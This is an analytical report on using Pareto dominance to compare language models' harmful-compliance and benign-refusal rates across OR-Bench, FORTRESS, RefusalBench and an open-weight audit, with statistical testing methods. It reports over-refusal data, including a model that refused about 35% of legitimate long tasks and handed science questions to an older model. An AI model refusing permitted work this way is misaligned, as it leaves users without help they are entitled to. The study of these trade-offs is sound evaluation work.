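Ties need a correction. A pair that ties on one rate adds nothing to *C* or *D*, but dominance still orders it. Let *s* be the share of pairs that tie on exactly one rate and *e* the share that tie on both. Then

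Share of ordered pairs = (1 + τ + *s* − *e*) / 2

| | τ | (1 + τ)/2 | Share with ties included | Share among pairs that differ on both rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | −0.74 | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| FORTRESS leaderboard | −0.59 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| RefusalBench leaderboard | −0.54 | 23% | 35% | 12% |
| Open-weight audit | −0.22 | 39% | 42% | 39% |

The simple formula comes within three points of the count for three of the tables. The exception is RefusalBench, where most of the ordered pairs involve a tie. Among pairs that differ on both rates, dominance does not order a larger share on RefusalBench than on OR-Bench.

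When a paper publishes a correlation but no table, the formula can still give a rough estimate of the share of model pairs that dominance orders. Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. The error on a toxic prompt is accepting it, so the correlation between the two error rates is −0.89. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks on the two rates. If the rates roughly follow a joint normal distribution, it corresponds to a τ of about −0.71. The formula then predicts that dominance orders 14% of pairs, which matches the actual share.

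Some experiments in the OR-Bench paper suggest why its τ is so low. Cui and colleagues applied several published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards, to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Most of the defences made the models refuse more toxic prompts and more benign ones. They also gave four models a system prompt asking them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more toxic prompts but about 55% more benign ones, and Mistral Large refused about 20% more toxic prompts and 10% more benign ones. Mistral's trade-off was much better, but all four models refused more of both kinds of prompt, so none dominated the same model without the system prompt. If developers mostly have tools that reduce one error by increasing the other, a table of their models will contain few dominated pairs.

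### Ties at the ceiling

Grok 4.20 ranks first on the RefusalBench leaderboard. It refuses every dangerous prompt and only 3% of the benign ones, and it dominates 12 of the other 21 models. Seven of those 12 (four versions of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6) also refuse every dangerous prompt, but they refuse between 32% and 91% of the benign ones.

When two models both refuse every harmful prompt, the one that refuses fewer benign prompts dominates. Eight models refuse 100% of harmful prompts, forming 28 pairs. Dominance orders 27 of these, and the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, ties on both rates at the leaderboard's precision. None of the 27 pairs counts under safety dominance, which requires the dominant model to comply with fewer harmful prompts. By that standard, Grok dominates five models instead of 12.

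Grok refuses all the dangerous prompts and nearly none of the benign ones, as the test asks, so it is reasonable to rank it above Kimi K2.6, which refuses 91% of benign prompts. But the eight models that tie on the dangerous prompts may do so because the test is too limited to separate them. It has only 15 dangerous prompts, each asked five times, and a longer or subtler set might reveal differences. Grok refuses 82% of the 47 dual-use prompts, while the seven models that tie with it refuse between 88% and 100%. If the dual-use prompts served as the harmful group, Grok would lose its wins over those seven models and keep its other five. Whether that would be a fairer comparison depends on whether a model should refuse dual-use prompts at all, which Weidener and colleagues leave open.

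RefusalBench has a second cluster of ties at the other end, where nine models have a benign refusal rate of 0%. Ties within this group account for 33 more of the ordered pairs. Some of these zeros come from rounding. The paper by Weidener and colleagues reports that Nemotron 3 Super refused 67 of 75 attempts on the dangerous prompts, or 0.893, and had a J of 0.889. The difference of 0.004 corresponds to one refusal in the 235 benign answers. On the leaderboard, Nemotron 3 Super appears to dominate Gemini Flash Lite, which also shows 0%. If Gemini refused no benign prompts, the two models are actually incomparable.

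The audit has a smaller cluster of five models at 0.00% harmful compliance on OR-Bench. Al Hasan and Biswas's rule, which removes a model only if another model beats it on both rates, would keep six of the 22 models on their list of best trade-offs. One of the six is Llama 2 7B, which refuses 10.38% of benign prompts, although Qwen 2.5 32B has the same harm rate and refuses 0.17%. The ordinary definition of dominance leaves only Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral 7B.

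### Why do two studies find such different correlations?

Al Hasan and Biswas call the near-zero correlation between their two error rates (−0.032) their most fundamental result. They argue that how often a model refuses benign prompts gives "essentially no information" about how it handles harmful ones. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 and concluded that most models simply accept more over-refusal in exchange for safety. Both papers used OR-Bench prompts, yet their conclusions appear to conflict.

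Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. The audit reports a Pearson correlation, which uses the rates themselves and is very sensitive to extreme values. Airavata refuses 41% of benign prompts, while no other model refuses more than 11.12%, and Airavata's harm rate is also well above average. Without it, the Pearson correlation across the remaining 21 rows is about −0.38. The Spearman correlation, which limits the influence of any one model, is −0.32 for all 22 rows, and this is the figure to compare with OR-Bench's −0.89. The trade-off is still much weaker than in OR-Bench, but "no information" is too strong a description.

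The two papers also count different things as harmful compliance. Cui and colleagues count every toxic prompt that the model doesn't refuse. Their two rates therefore measure the same behaviour on two sets of prompts, and a model that becomes readier to refuse will almost automatically do better on one and worse on the other. In the audit, a model can avoid both errors by answering a toxic prompt harmlessly, so the link is looser. Five models appear in both studies, and the audit gives all of them lower harm rates:

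| | Accepts toxic prompts (Cui and colleagues) | Unsafe compliance (Al Hasan and Biswas) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 0.46% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 15.0% | 4.30% |

Different judges probably explain some of the gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if many of the accepted prompts received harmless answers.

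The share of pairs in which one model dominates the other also depends on which models are compared. It tends to be higher when a table mixes very good and very poor models than when it compares near equals. Three models in the audit, the 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5, refuse less than 1% of benign prompts and give unsafe answers to less than 0.2% of toxic ones. They are the dominant model in 46 of the 96 pairs that have one, and leaving them out lowers the share from 42% to 29%. The only Qwen models Cui and colleagues tested were from the older 1.5 series, and few of the models in their study did well on both kinds of prompt. The audit also includes models made for particular regions or languages, some of which do badly on both. Leaving out seven of these (Airavata, Baichuan 2, Bllossom, Jais, Rakuten, Silma and Teuken) lowers the share to 35%.

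Finally, Cui and colleagues used the hard subset of benign prompts while the audit used the full set, and this difference alone can change the order of models.

These differences make the two results compatible. Among models from large developers in 2023 and 2024, those that refused more toxic prompts nearly always refused more benign ones too. The audit found exceptions in a few newer models, which have low error rates on both kinds of prompt.

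### Do new models dominate the ones they replace?

Developers often present a new model as safer than the last one. The four tables contain 31 pairs of consecutive tested releases in the same line, such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Grouping models into lines is partly a judgement; here GPT-4o follows GPT-4 Turbo, and o3 follows o1.

| | Steps | New model dominates | Old model dominates | Incomparable | Tie on both |
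|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| FORTRESS leaderboard | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| RefusalBench leaderboard | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open-weight audit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 3 | 5 | 22 | 1 |

A new model dominated its predecessor in only three of the 31 steps, and the old model dominated the new one in five.

On OR-Bench, each of the 13 steps to a newer model improved one rate and worsened the other. In nine of them, the new model refused fewer benign prompts and accepted more toxic ones. Over three releases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the hard benign prompts fell from 57% to 38% and then 13%, while its acceptance of toxic prompts rose from 5% to 8% and then 38%. Cui and colleagues say that the falling refusal rates of newer models indicate progress in safety alignment, but this leaves out the acceptance of toxic prompts, which they themselves note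 rose for GPT-3.5 and Llama. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 21.3% of toxic prompts and refused 9.7% of benign ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 0.6% and refused 88%.

The FORTRESS leaderboard has one clear improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini has a risk score of 21.49 and refuses 5.14% of benign prompts, against 30.05 and 5.65% for o3-mini. In three other steps the older model comes out ahead on both measures:

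| Older model | Risk score | Benign refusals | Newer model | Risk score | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% | GPT-4.1 | 53.02 | 2.87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09% | Llama 3.3 70B | 44.79 | 2.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 54.89 | 1.38% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58% |

The risk scores of the two Llama models differ by only 0.61 points, and the two Gemini versions differ by only about two refusals, so neither result is strong evidence.

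The same leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4 both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The thinking mode dominates, with a risk score of 24.76 against 27.61 and benign refusals of 1.89% against 2.52%. For Claude Sonnet 4, thinking lowers the risk score by six points but raises benign refusals by 0.2 percentage points, so neither mode dominates the other.

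In the audit, Qwen 2.5 7B dominates Qwen 2 7B, and Llama 2 7B dominates Llama 3 8B. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal behaviour is stable within a family, so one release represents the others reasonably well. They base this on ToxiGen, one of the sets about demographic groups. The Llama family looks less stable on the OR-Bench prompts, where the refusal rate on benign prompts falls from 11.12% for Llama 3 8B to 3.67% for Llama 3.1 8B.

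The four versions of Claude Opus in RefusalBench all refuse every dangerous prompt, so they differ only in the share of benign prompts they refuse: 33% for versions 4.5 and 4.6, 77% for 4.7 and 57% for 4.8. Version 4.6 dominates 4.7, and 4.8 dominates 4.7 but not 4.6. The comparisons with 4.8 are less secure, because two of the three judges changed before that version was tested. Weidener and colleagues also found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they attribute more to the service through which users reach the models than to the models' own reasoning. The jump from 33% to 77% may therefore reflect a stricter filter in front of a similar model.

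### The newest models

For models from late 2026, one of the two rates is often missing. The FORTRESS page also has a longer chart with 96 entries, ordered by risk score alone. GPT 6.2 Astra scores 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60. The chart omits benign refusal rates, so it can't show that any of the three dominates the model it replaced.

A single rate can still rule out dominance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, has a risk score of 12.96, lower than all three newer models, so none of them can dominate it on this benchmark, however few benign prompts they refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses 21% of benign prompts, so it could dominate a newer model only if that model refused at least as many. Most likely the newer models are incomparable with it, and it ranks first by risk mostly because it is more cautious.

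OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also reports a large gain on harmful requests. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Sol therefore can't dominate Astra on this set. Whether Astra dominates Sol depends on how often each refuses legitimate security work, because Astra could have gained on the jailbreak requests just by refusing more readily.

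System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, often cover both errors. A card from Anthropic has separate sections on requests that violate its policies and on benign ones, which is the layout that a dominance test needs. The summaries at the front of such cards rarely amount to a claim of dominance, though:

- Anthropic reports that on cyber-related tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more. On those tests the two are incomparable.
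- Claude Opus 5 performs "comparably" to Opus 4.8 according to Anthropic, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. Two models can be comparable in this loose sense whether or not one dominates the other.
- Anthropic calls the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

Google publishes changes instead of rates. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of +0.10% ("non-egregious") in its text safety evaluation compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* compares that model with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the same way. In principle, changes are enough to test for dominance if it is clear which direction is better, because dominance depends on which model is better on each rate, not the size of the gap. For the other rate, both documents say that the new model keeps unjustified refusals low, but a low rate may still have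 risen slightly, which would be enough to prevent dominance.

#### Filters outside the model

Many companies now place a separate filter in front of the model, which may block a prompt before it reaches the model. Knight and colleagues give a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of 0, but they do not count a blocked benign prompt as a refusal. This rule favours heavily filtered models. Suppose a model has a risk score of 20 and refuses 5% of benign prompts, and its developer adds a filter that blocks one prompt in ten at random. The risk score falls to 18. The benign refusal rate stays at 5% if the tester leaves blocked prompts out of the total, and falls to 4.5% if the tester includes them. Either way, the filtered model dominates the unfiltered one, even though the filter blocks harmful and benign prompts at the same rate and users lose a tenth of their harmless requests. A fair dominance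 test would have to count blocked benign prompts as refusals.

Results for Claude Fable 5 show that the choice of prompts can matter a lot in practice. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Outside testers triggered the filters in other areas. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a testing company, found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

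When Fable 5 hands a question over to an older model, the user still gets an answer, but not from the model under test, so it is hard to say whether this is a refusal. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted each refusal as a failure. Anyone running a dominance test must also decide whether to count the older model's answers as help. If they count, Fable 5 may have a low benign refusal rate on biology questions, and if they don't, the rate is close to 100%.

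## What happens when dominance must hold in every harm category?

An overall rate averages over very different kinds of request. On OR-Bench, Gemini 1.0 Pro accepts 1.6% of the toxic prompts about hate and 47.6% of those about privacy, so its overall harmful compliance rate of 21.3% is a poor estimate of either. A hospital that wants to protect patient records needs to know the privacy rate.

Per-category dominance is a stricter test that is applied separately to each of *m* categories of prompts. In category *j*, a model has harmful compliance rate *h*ⱼ and benign refusal rate *r*ⱼ.

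**Model A dominates model B per category if *h*ⱼ(A) ≤ *h*ⱼ(B) and *r*ⱼ(A) ≤ *r*ⱼ(B) in every category, with a strict inequality in at least one place.**

The safety version also requires A to comply less often with harmful prompts in at least one category. With *m* categories there are 2*m* conditions, and failing any one of them leaves the pair unranked.

### How the overall rates follow from the categories

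An overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates:

*h*(A) = *w*₁*h*₁(A) + *w*₂*h*₂(A) + … + *w*ₘ*h*ₘ(A)

Here *w*ⱼ is the share of harmful prompts that fall in category *j*. If both models answer the same prompts, the weights are the same for both. A is then no worse overall because it is no worse in any category, and it is strictly better overall if it is strictly better in at least one. The same argument works for benign refusals, so per-category dominance implies dominance on the overall rates.

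The test builder set the weight of each category by deciding how many prompts to write about, say, fraud or violence, and real users will send a different mix. A model that dominates in every category has the better overall rates under any mix.

The argument holds only if both models answer the same prompts. Suppose A helps with 10% of harmful prompts in one category and 40% in another, while B helps with 12% and 45%. A is safer in both categories. But if four fifths of A's prompts come from the second category and four fifths of B's from the first, A's overall rate is 34%, higher than B's 18.6%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

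For dominance in every category to imply overall dominance, each prompt must also belong to only one category. Suppose one category contains harmful prompts 1 and 2, and another contains prompts 2 and 3. Model A helps with prompts 1 and 3, and model B helps only with prompt 2. Each model makes one error in each category, but A makes two errors in total and B makes one. If A also refuses fewer benign prompts, it dominates B in every category but not overall.

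A model can have better overall rates than another and still be worse in some category, and on OR-Bench it nearly always is.

### Twenty conditions on OR-Bench

Cui and colleagues publish both rates for 32 models in ten categories: deception, harassment, harmful, hate, illegal, privacy, self-harm, sexual, unethical and violence. This gives 20 conditions for each pair of models. The counts below are again new calculations from their tables.

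Of the 70 pairs that dominance orders on the overall rates, only two pass all 20 conditions. In both, the better model is the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo:

- It dominates Llama 3 70B, with one tie. Both accept 3.8% of the toxic prompts in the illegal category.
- It dominates the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with three ties, in harmful compliance on illegal, self-harm and violent prompts.

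The other 30 models are all undominated, compared with 11 on the overall rates.

Nine more pairs fail exactly one condition. The last column gives the gap as a number of prompts, which the printed percentages imply.

| Better model overall | Worse model overall | Condition that fails | Rates | Gap in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mistral Medium | Refusals, hate | 5.6% v 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Mistral Small | Compliance, harassment | 6.5% v 3.9% | 2 |
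| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Compliance, sexual | 7.6% v 5.1% | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma 7B | Refusals, privacy | 16.0% v 14.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen 1.5 7B | Compliance, violence | 12.3% v 9.6% | 2 |
| GPT-4 preview (January 2024) | Qwen 1.5 7B | Compliance, violence | 12.3% v 9.6% | 2 |
| GPT-4 preview (January 2024) | Llama 3 70B | Refusals, harassment | 19.1% v 17.0% | 1 |
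| GPT-4 preview (January 2024) | Gemma 7B | Compliance, sexual | 20.3% v 10.1% | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Compliance, privacy | 1.6% v 0.0% | 1 |

Eight of the nine failures depend on a difference of three prompts or fewer, and with so few prompts in each category, chance alone could produce gaps of that size. GPT-4o does at least as well as Mistral Medium on 19 of 20 conditions, but letting the majority of categories decide can produce cyclic rankings, as majorities across tests did in the earlier example.

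Other failures reflect real differences between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B all dominate Claude 3 Opus on the overall rates, but they do worse on benign sexual prompts, refusing between 77% and 91% of them compared with 39.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus also accepts 11.4% of toxic sexual prompts, far more than the other four. In every other category it refuses at least 90% of benign prompts, so it seems to apply a looser standard to sexual content, which its overall rates don't show.

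GPT-4 Turbo is also weak in one category, violence. It accepts only 3.5% of toxic prompts overall but 12.3% of violent ones, which eliminates five of its 13 wins. Llama 3 8B is worse overall, accepting 5.0% of toxic prompts and refusing 69.3% of benign ones, but it accepts only 2.7% of violent prompts. The operator of a service where violence is the main danger therefore has good reason not to treat GPT-4 Turbo as the safer of the two.

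Judging from the percentages, seven of the newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 series, appear to have answered a slightly smaller set of toxic prompts than the rest. This flaw in the data doesn't affect these results, because none of the seven appears in either surviving pair or in the table of near misses.

### Why the order thins out

Suppose someone compares two models on *k* criteria, there are no ties, and the criteria are independent, so that doing well on one gives no hint about the others. Each criterion then works like a coin toss. The chance that A wins all *k* tosses is 2⁻ᵏ, and the chance that B wins them all is the same. The chance that dominance orders the pair is therefore

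2 · 2⁻ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ

This probability is 1 in 2 with two criteria, 1 in 32 with six, and 1 in 524,288 with 20. If OR-Bench's 20 criteria were independent, about 0.001 of its 496 pairs would be ordered on average. The table compares this prediction with the actual counts and also gives the counts for FORTRESS, which has three domains and therefore six criteria.

| | Criteria | All pairs | Expected if independent | Actual |
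|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, overall | 2 | 496 | 248 | 70 |
| OR-Bench, ten categories | 20 | 496 | 0.001 | 2 |
| FORTRESS, overall | 2 | 325 | 162.5 | 77 |
| FORTRESS, three domains | 6 | 325 | 10.2 | 29 |

On the overall rates, dominance orders far fewer pairs than independence predicts, because of the trade-off between the two errors described earlier. When dominance must hold in every category, it orders more pairs than independence predicts, because results in different categories are correlated. A model that refuses readily in one category usually refuses readily in the rest. If models ranked in the same order in every category, the 20 conditions would reduce to two and all 70 pairs would remain ordered. The rankings vary enough across categories that dominance orders only two of the 496 pairs, about as many as it would with nine independent criteria.

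This problem is well known in optimisation, where researchers often compare designs on many goals at once. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes how adding goals makes a given solution more likely to be undominated, so dominance discriminates less between solutions. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) calculates how fast this happens for *n* independent random points. At about 2 log₂ *n* dimensions, the expected number of dominated points is close to one. For 32 models that means ten criteria, and a per-category test on OR-Bench has 20. The threshold is only a rough guide because real models are correlated, but it suggests that such a test will usually leave almost every model undominated, whatever the models are like.

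### Three domains on FORTRESS

The FORTRESS results hold up much better. Knight and colleagues divide their 500 public prompt pairs into three domains: 132 on political violence and terrorism, 188 on criminal and financial activities, and 180 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Among the five open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B was the only one to dominate another, and its win over Mixtral 8x22B survives in every domain:

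| | Political violence and terrorism | Criminal and financial | Weapons and explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score, Llama 3.1 70B | 44.68 | 46.30 | 49.38 |
| Risk score, Mixtral 8x22B | 60.53 | 58.97 | 61.83 |
| Benign refusals, Llama 3.1 70B | 2.27% | 1.06% | 0.56% |
| Benign refusals, Mixtral 8x22B | 2.27% | 3.19% | 1.67% |

The only tie is in benign refusals about political violence and terrorism, where each model refuses three prompts of 132.

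Across all 26 models, dominance orders 77 pairs overall, and 29 of those (38%) also pass in every domain, compared with 3% on OR-Bench. (The earlier count of 67 pairs used leaderboard figures; this one uses the paper's figures, which cover only the public prompts.) Much of the difference from OR-Bench arises because a pair must meet six conditions here instead of 20. The domains may also be more alike than OR-Bench's categories, since the same group of red teamers attacked all three with similar tricks.

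Some of the pairs that fail show large reversals between categories. Claude Opus 4 with thinking dominates OpenAI's o3-mini overall, with a risk score of 26.45 against 30.77 and benign refusals of 1.70% against 5.00%. Its risk score is about half of o3-mini's on weapons and explosives (14.74 against 28.10) but higher on criminal and financial prompts (39.38 against 32.85). A bank worried about fraud could therefore choose o3-mini, while a government worried about nerve agents could choose Claude Opus 4.

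The breakdown also reveals a possible problem with Claude Opus 4's refusal rates. The weapons domain has 180 benign prompts, but the thinking version's rate of 0.65% matches one refusal in about 154, which suggests that about 26 prompts are missing. Anthropic's filter most likely blocked them, since Knight and colleagues don't count a benign prompt as refused when a filter blocks it. Counting them as refusals would raise the rate to about 15%. The version without thinking shows the same pattern. If blocked prompts were included, the two versions would lose all six of their per-domain wins, and the total would fall from 29 to 23.

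### Differences between demographic groups

Categories can also describe the people a prompt is about. ToxiGen is a large set of hateful and harmless statements, and Al Hasan and Biswas break down their results on it by 13 groups, such as Muslims, women and people with mental disabilities. Each group has about 15,000 to 21,000 prompts, including both toxic and benign ones.

On ToxiGen, differences in harm rates alone are enough to break dominance in a category. Jais, a model for the Middle East, dominates the Indian model Airavata overall, giving unsafe answers to 2.38% of toxic prompts against 4.22% and refusing 31% of benign prompts against 50%. But on toxic prompts about Chinese people, Jais gives unsafe answers more often (3.61% against 2.96%). This group has thousands of prompts, so the reversal is less likely to be due to chance than the one-prompt failures on OR-Bench.

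The highest rate in the table is Airavata's 8.99% on prompts about mental disability, more than twice its overall rate. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect prominent racial and religious groups well but protect disabled people much less. They suggest that developers' training data contain too few examples of abuse aimed at disabled people.

Their own table gives this conclusion little support outside Airavata. Mental disability is the single worst group only for Airavata, and physical disability is not the worst group for any model. Only six of the 22 models in the table have a higher harm rate on mental disability than on ToxiGen as a whole, and eleven have a lower one. DeepSeek R1 7B gives unsafe answers to 0.59% of toxic prompts about Jewish people and 0.05% of those about mental disability, the opposite of the claimed pattern. The table does show that the group with the highest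 harm rate differs between models, which is why per-category dominance fails.

Benign refusals also vary by group. Llama 3.1 8B refuses 8.61% of ToxiGen's benign prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. The related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. An overall refusal rate doesn't show that some users encounter such mistakes about twice as often as the average.

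Comparing a model's refusal rates between groups can mislead if one group's prompts are more often toxic, because even a fair model will refuse more of them. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by estimating how often a model would refuse each group's prompts if every group had the same mix of toxic and benign ones. The correction changes Llama 3 8B's rates by up to 1.16 percentage points. A dominance test doesn't need this correction because it gives both models the same prompts and treats toxic and benign ones separately.

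### Can anyone destroy dominance by splitting the categories?

One objection to per-category dominance is that it depends on the choice of categories. Splitting a category can remove dominance but never create it, because the rate for the whole category is an average of the rates for its parts. If an older model dominates a developer's new one, the developer could keep dividing the prompts into smaller categories until the new model does better in one of them, and then announce that the two models are incomparable.

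The objection is correct. The trick works whenever A makes an error on at least one prompt that B handles correctly, because the developer can put that prompt in its own category, and A then no longer dominates. If B makes every error that A makes and at least one more, no division of the prompts can undo A's dominance.

Some pairs of models pass this extreme test. In the RefusalBench comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that version 4.6 refused, plus 23 more. With the 15 dangerous prompts as the harmful group, and counting each model's majority answer, version 4.6 therefore dominates no matter how finely the prompts are divided. Most pairs would fail, though, because one model's mistakes rarely include all of the other's.

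Conversely, a developer who wants to claim dominance can merge categories until the one where dominance fails disappears. Reporting only the overall rates merges all the categories into one, so refusing to use categories doesn't avoid the problem.

The simplest defence is to fix the categories before testing any model. FORTRESS offers a good basis because Knight and colleagues tie each of its ten subdomains to existing law. The chemical weapons prompts, for example, correspond to a US criminal statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But categories fixed in advance can still be unsuitable. The illegal weapons subdomain has only nine prompts, and one prompt can belong to several subdomains, so even the link between subdomain rates and overall rates would not hold.

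OR-Bench has a different problem because its categories "harmful", "illegal" and "unethical" overlap. A language model assigned each prompt exactly one label. It labeled a request to manipulate financial records without detection "illegal", though "deception" or "unethical" would fit as well. Cui and colleagues accept that no definition of such categories will work for everyone. Different labels would move prompts between categories, which could change the results, since a single prompt decides three of the nine near misses.

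Grouping categories by severity reduces the number of conditions. If self-harm and violence form one group for serious physical harm, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 1.5 7B each accept nine of the group's 165 toxic prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo now dominates Qwen. So does the January preview of GPT-4, and the number of pairs where dominance holds rises from two to four. However, good behaviour on self-harm now makes up for bad behaviour on violence, which per-category dominance is supposed to rule out.

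Another option is to allow a margin, so that a model can be slightly worse in a category and still dominate. Optimisation researchers use a similar idea, called ε-dominance. *Stochastic convergence of random search to fixed size Pareto set approximations* (2007) uses it to replace a very large undominated set with a small one that comes within a tolerance ε of every option. On OR-Bench, allowing a margin of five percentage points on each of the 20 rates, while still requiring dominance on the overall rates, keeps 16 pairs.

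But a margin can make dominance intransitive. Suppose three models accept 8%, 4% and 0% of violent prompts. With a five-point margin, the first can still dominate the second, and the second can still dominate the third, but the first can't dominate the third. One margin also doesn't suit every category. Five points is a trivial difference when two models refuse over 90% of benign prompts, but a large one for toxic self-harm prompts, since most models accept none of them.

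The last option is to require dominance overall and add conditions only for the gravest categories. The table shows how many of the 70 OR-Bench pairs survive under different additional requirements:

| Requirement beyond dominance on the overall rates | Pairs that survive |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| No more harmful compliance on self-harm or violence | 44 |
| No more harmful compliance on self-harm, violence or sexual content | 30 |
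| At most five points worse on any of the 20 rates | 16 |
| No more harmful compliance in any category | 14 |
| No worse on any of the 20 rates | 2 |

Requiring no extra harm in the gravest categories seems the most reasonable of these rules for most purposes. It stops a model from winning overall while being more dangerous in those categories, and it doesn't let one extra refusal about hate speech cancel a large advantage everywhere else. But someone has to decide which categories are grave, which brings back some of the value judgement that dominance was meant to avoid. On OR-Bench, the decision about sexual content alone determines the result for 14 pairs. One of the toxic prompts in that category asks for discreet ways to have sex in public, and people will disagree about whether it should count as grave alongside a request for instructions to make a tear gas grenade.

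## How many prompts does it take to establish dominance?

On the FORTRESS leaderboard, OpenAI's o1 fails to dominate Claude Sonnet 4 only because its benign refusal rate is 0.01 percentage points higher, a difference of less than one prompt. The benign prompts are also only a sample of those the test could have included, and a slightly different sample could easily have reversed the order of the two refusal rates.

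A 95% confidence interval shows how much a measured rate could vary with the choice of prompts. If testers repeated the measurement many times with fresh prompts and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a refusal rate of 5% on 1,010 prompts, the interval is about ±1.35 percentage points, more than a hundred times the gap that decided the comparison.

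The evidence on risk is much better. Knight and colleagues report a risk score of 19.38 ± 2.85 for o1 and 24.37 ± 3.07 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the errors are independent and these are 95% intervals, the difference is 5.0 ± 4.2 points, since √(2.85² + 3.07²) = 4.2. This interval excludes zero even though the ranges for the two scores overlap, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. So the data support the claim that o1 is less risky but don't settle which model refuses more.

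### Two claims that must both pass

Safety dominance joins two claims, that A gives harmful help less often than B and that A refuses no more benign prompts. A tester can check them in five steps:

1. Before running either model, choose the pair, the prompts and a margin δ, the largest increase in benign refusals that will still count as "no more".
2. Give both models the same prompts.
3. Calculate the 95% interval for *h*(A) − *h*(B). The harm claim passes if the whole interval lies below zero.
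4. Calculate the 95% interval for *r*(A) − *r*(B). The refusal claim passes if the whole interval lies below δ.
5. Declare dominance only if both claims pass.

A false claim passes at most 2.5% of the time, because a 95% interval misses on each side 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the combined procedure an intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies it to trials that check whether two versions of a drug act alike.

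Testing two claims doesn't require a stricter standard for each one here, because both must pass to establish dominance. If A does not dominate B, at least one of the claims is false, and a false claim passes at most 2.5% of the time. Both claims can't pass more often than that, whether or not the two results are correlated. Similarly, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, requires no stricter standard for trials that must succeed on two measures, because they have only one path to success. Trials that can succeed on any one measure do need a stricter standard, because the chance of a false success rises to about 5% with two independent measures and about 22% with ten.

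Each claim should be tested at 2.5%, even though two independent tests at that level would both pass only 0.0625% of the time if both claims were false. Testing each claim at about 16% would bring that joint error back to 2.5%, but both claims are rarely false together. A model made much more cautious will almost certainly pass the harm test, so only the refusal test can prevent a false verdict. If the increase in refusals were exactly at the margin, the looser rule would pass the model about 16% of the time. The FDA rejects even a small relaxation, from 5% to 6% or 7%.

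Ordinary dominance is harder to test than safety dominance because A may be strictly better on either rate, which gives it two ways to pass, and because the test also needs a margin on harm. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) work out the correction for trials with this structure in *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority*. To keep the overall error at 5% with two measures, they test each one in their examples at between 2.5% and 4.6%, depending on the margins and on how closely the measures are correlated.

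### How large a margin counts as "no more"?

The margin is necessary because no finite test can prove that A refuses no more often than B. If the two models refuse equally often, the interval for the difference will nearly always extend above zero, no matter how many prompts the tester adds.

Checking whether A refuses significantly more than B cannot replace the margin, because a negative result does not prove equivalence, as Wellek and Blettner warn in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*. Treating a negative result as a pass would also reward bad testing. With 20 benign prompts, only a very large increase in refusals would be significant, so the easiest way to pass would be to use very few prompts. Under a margin, using fewer prompts widens the interval and makes the claim harder to establish.

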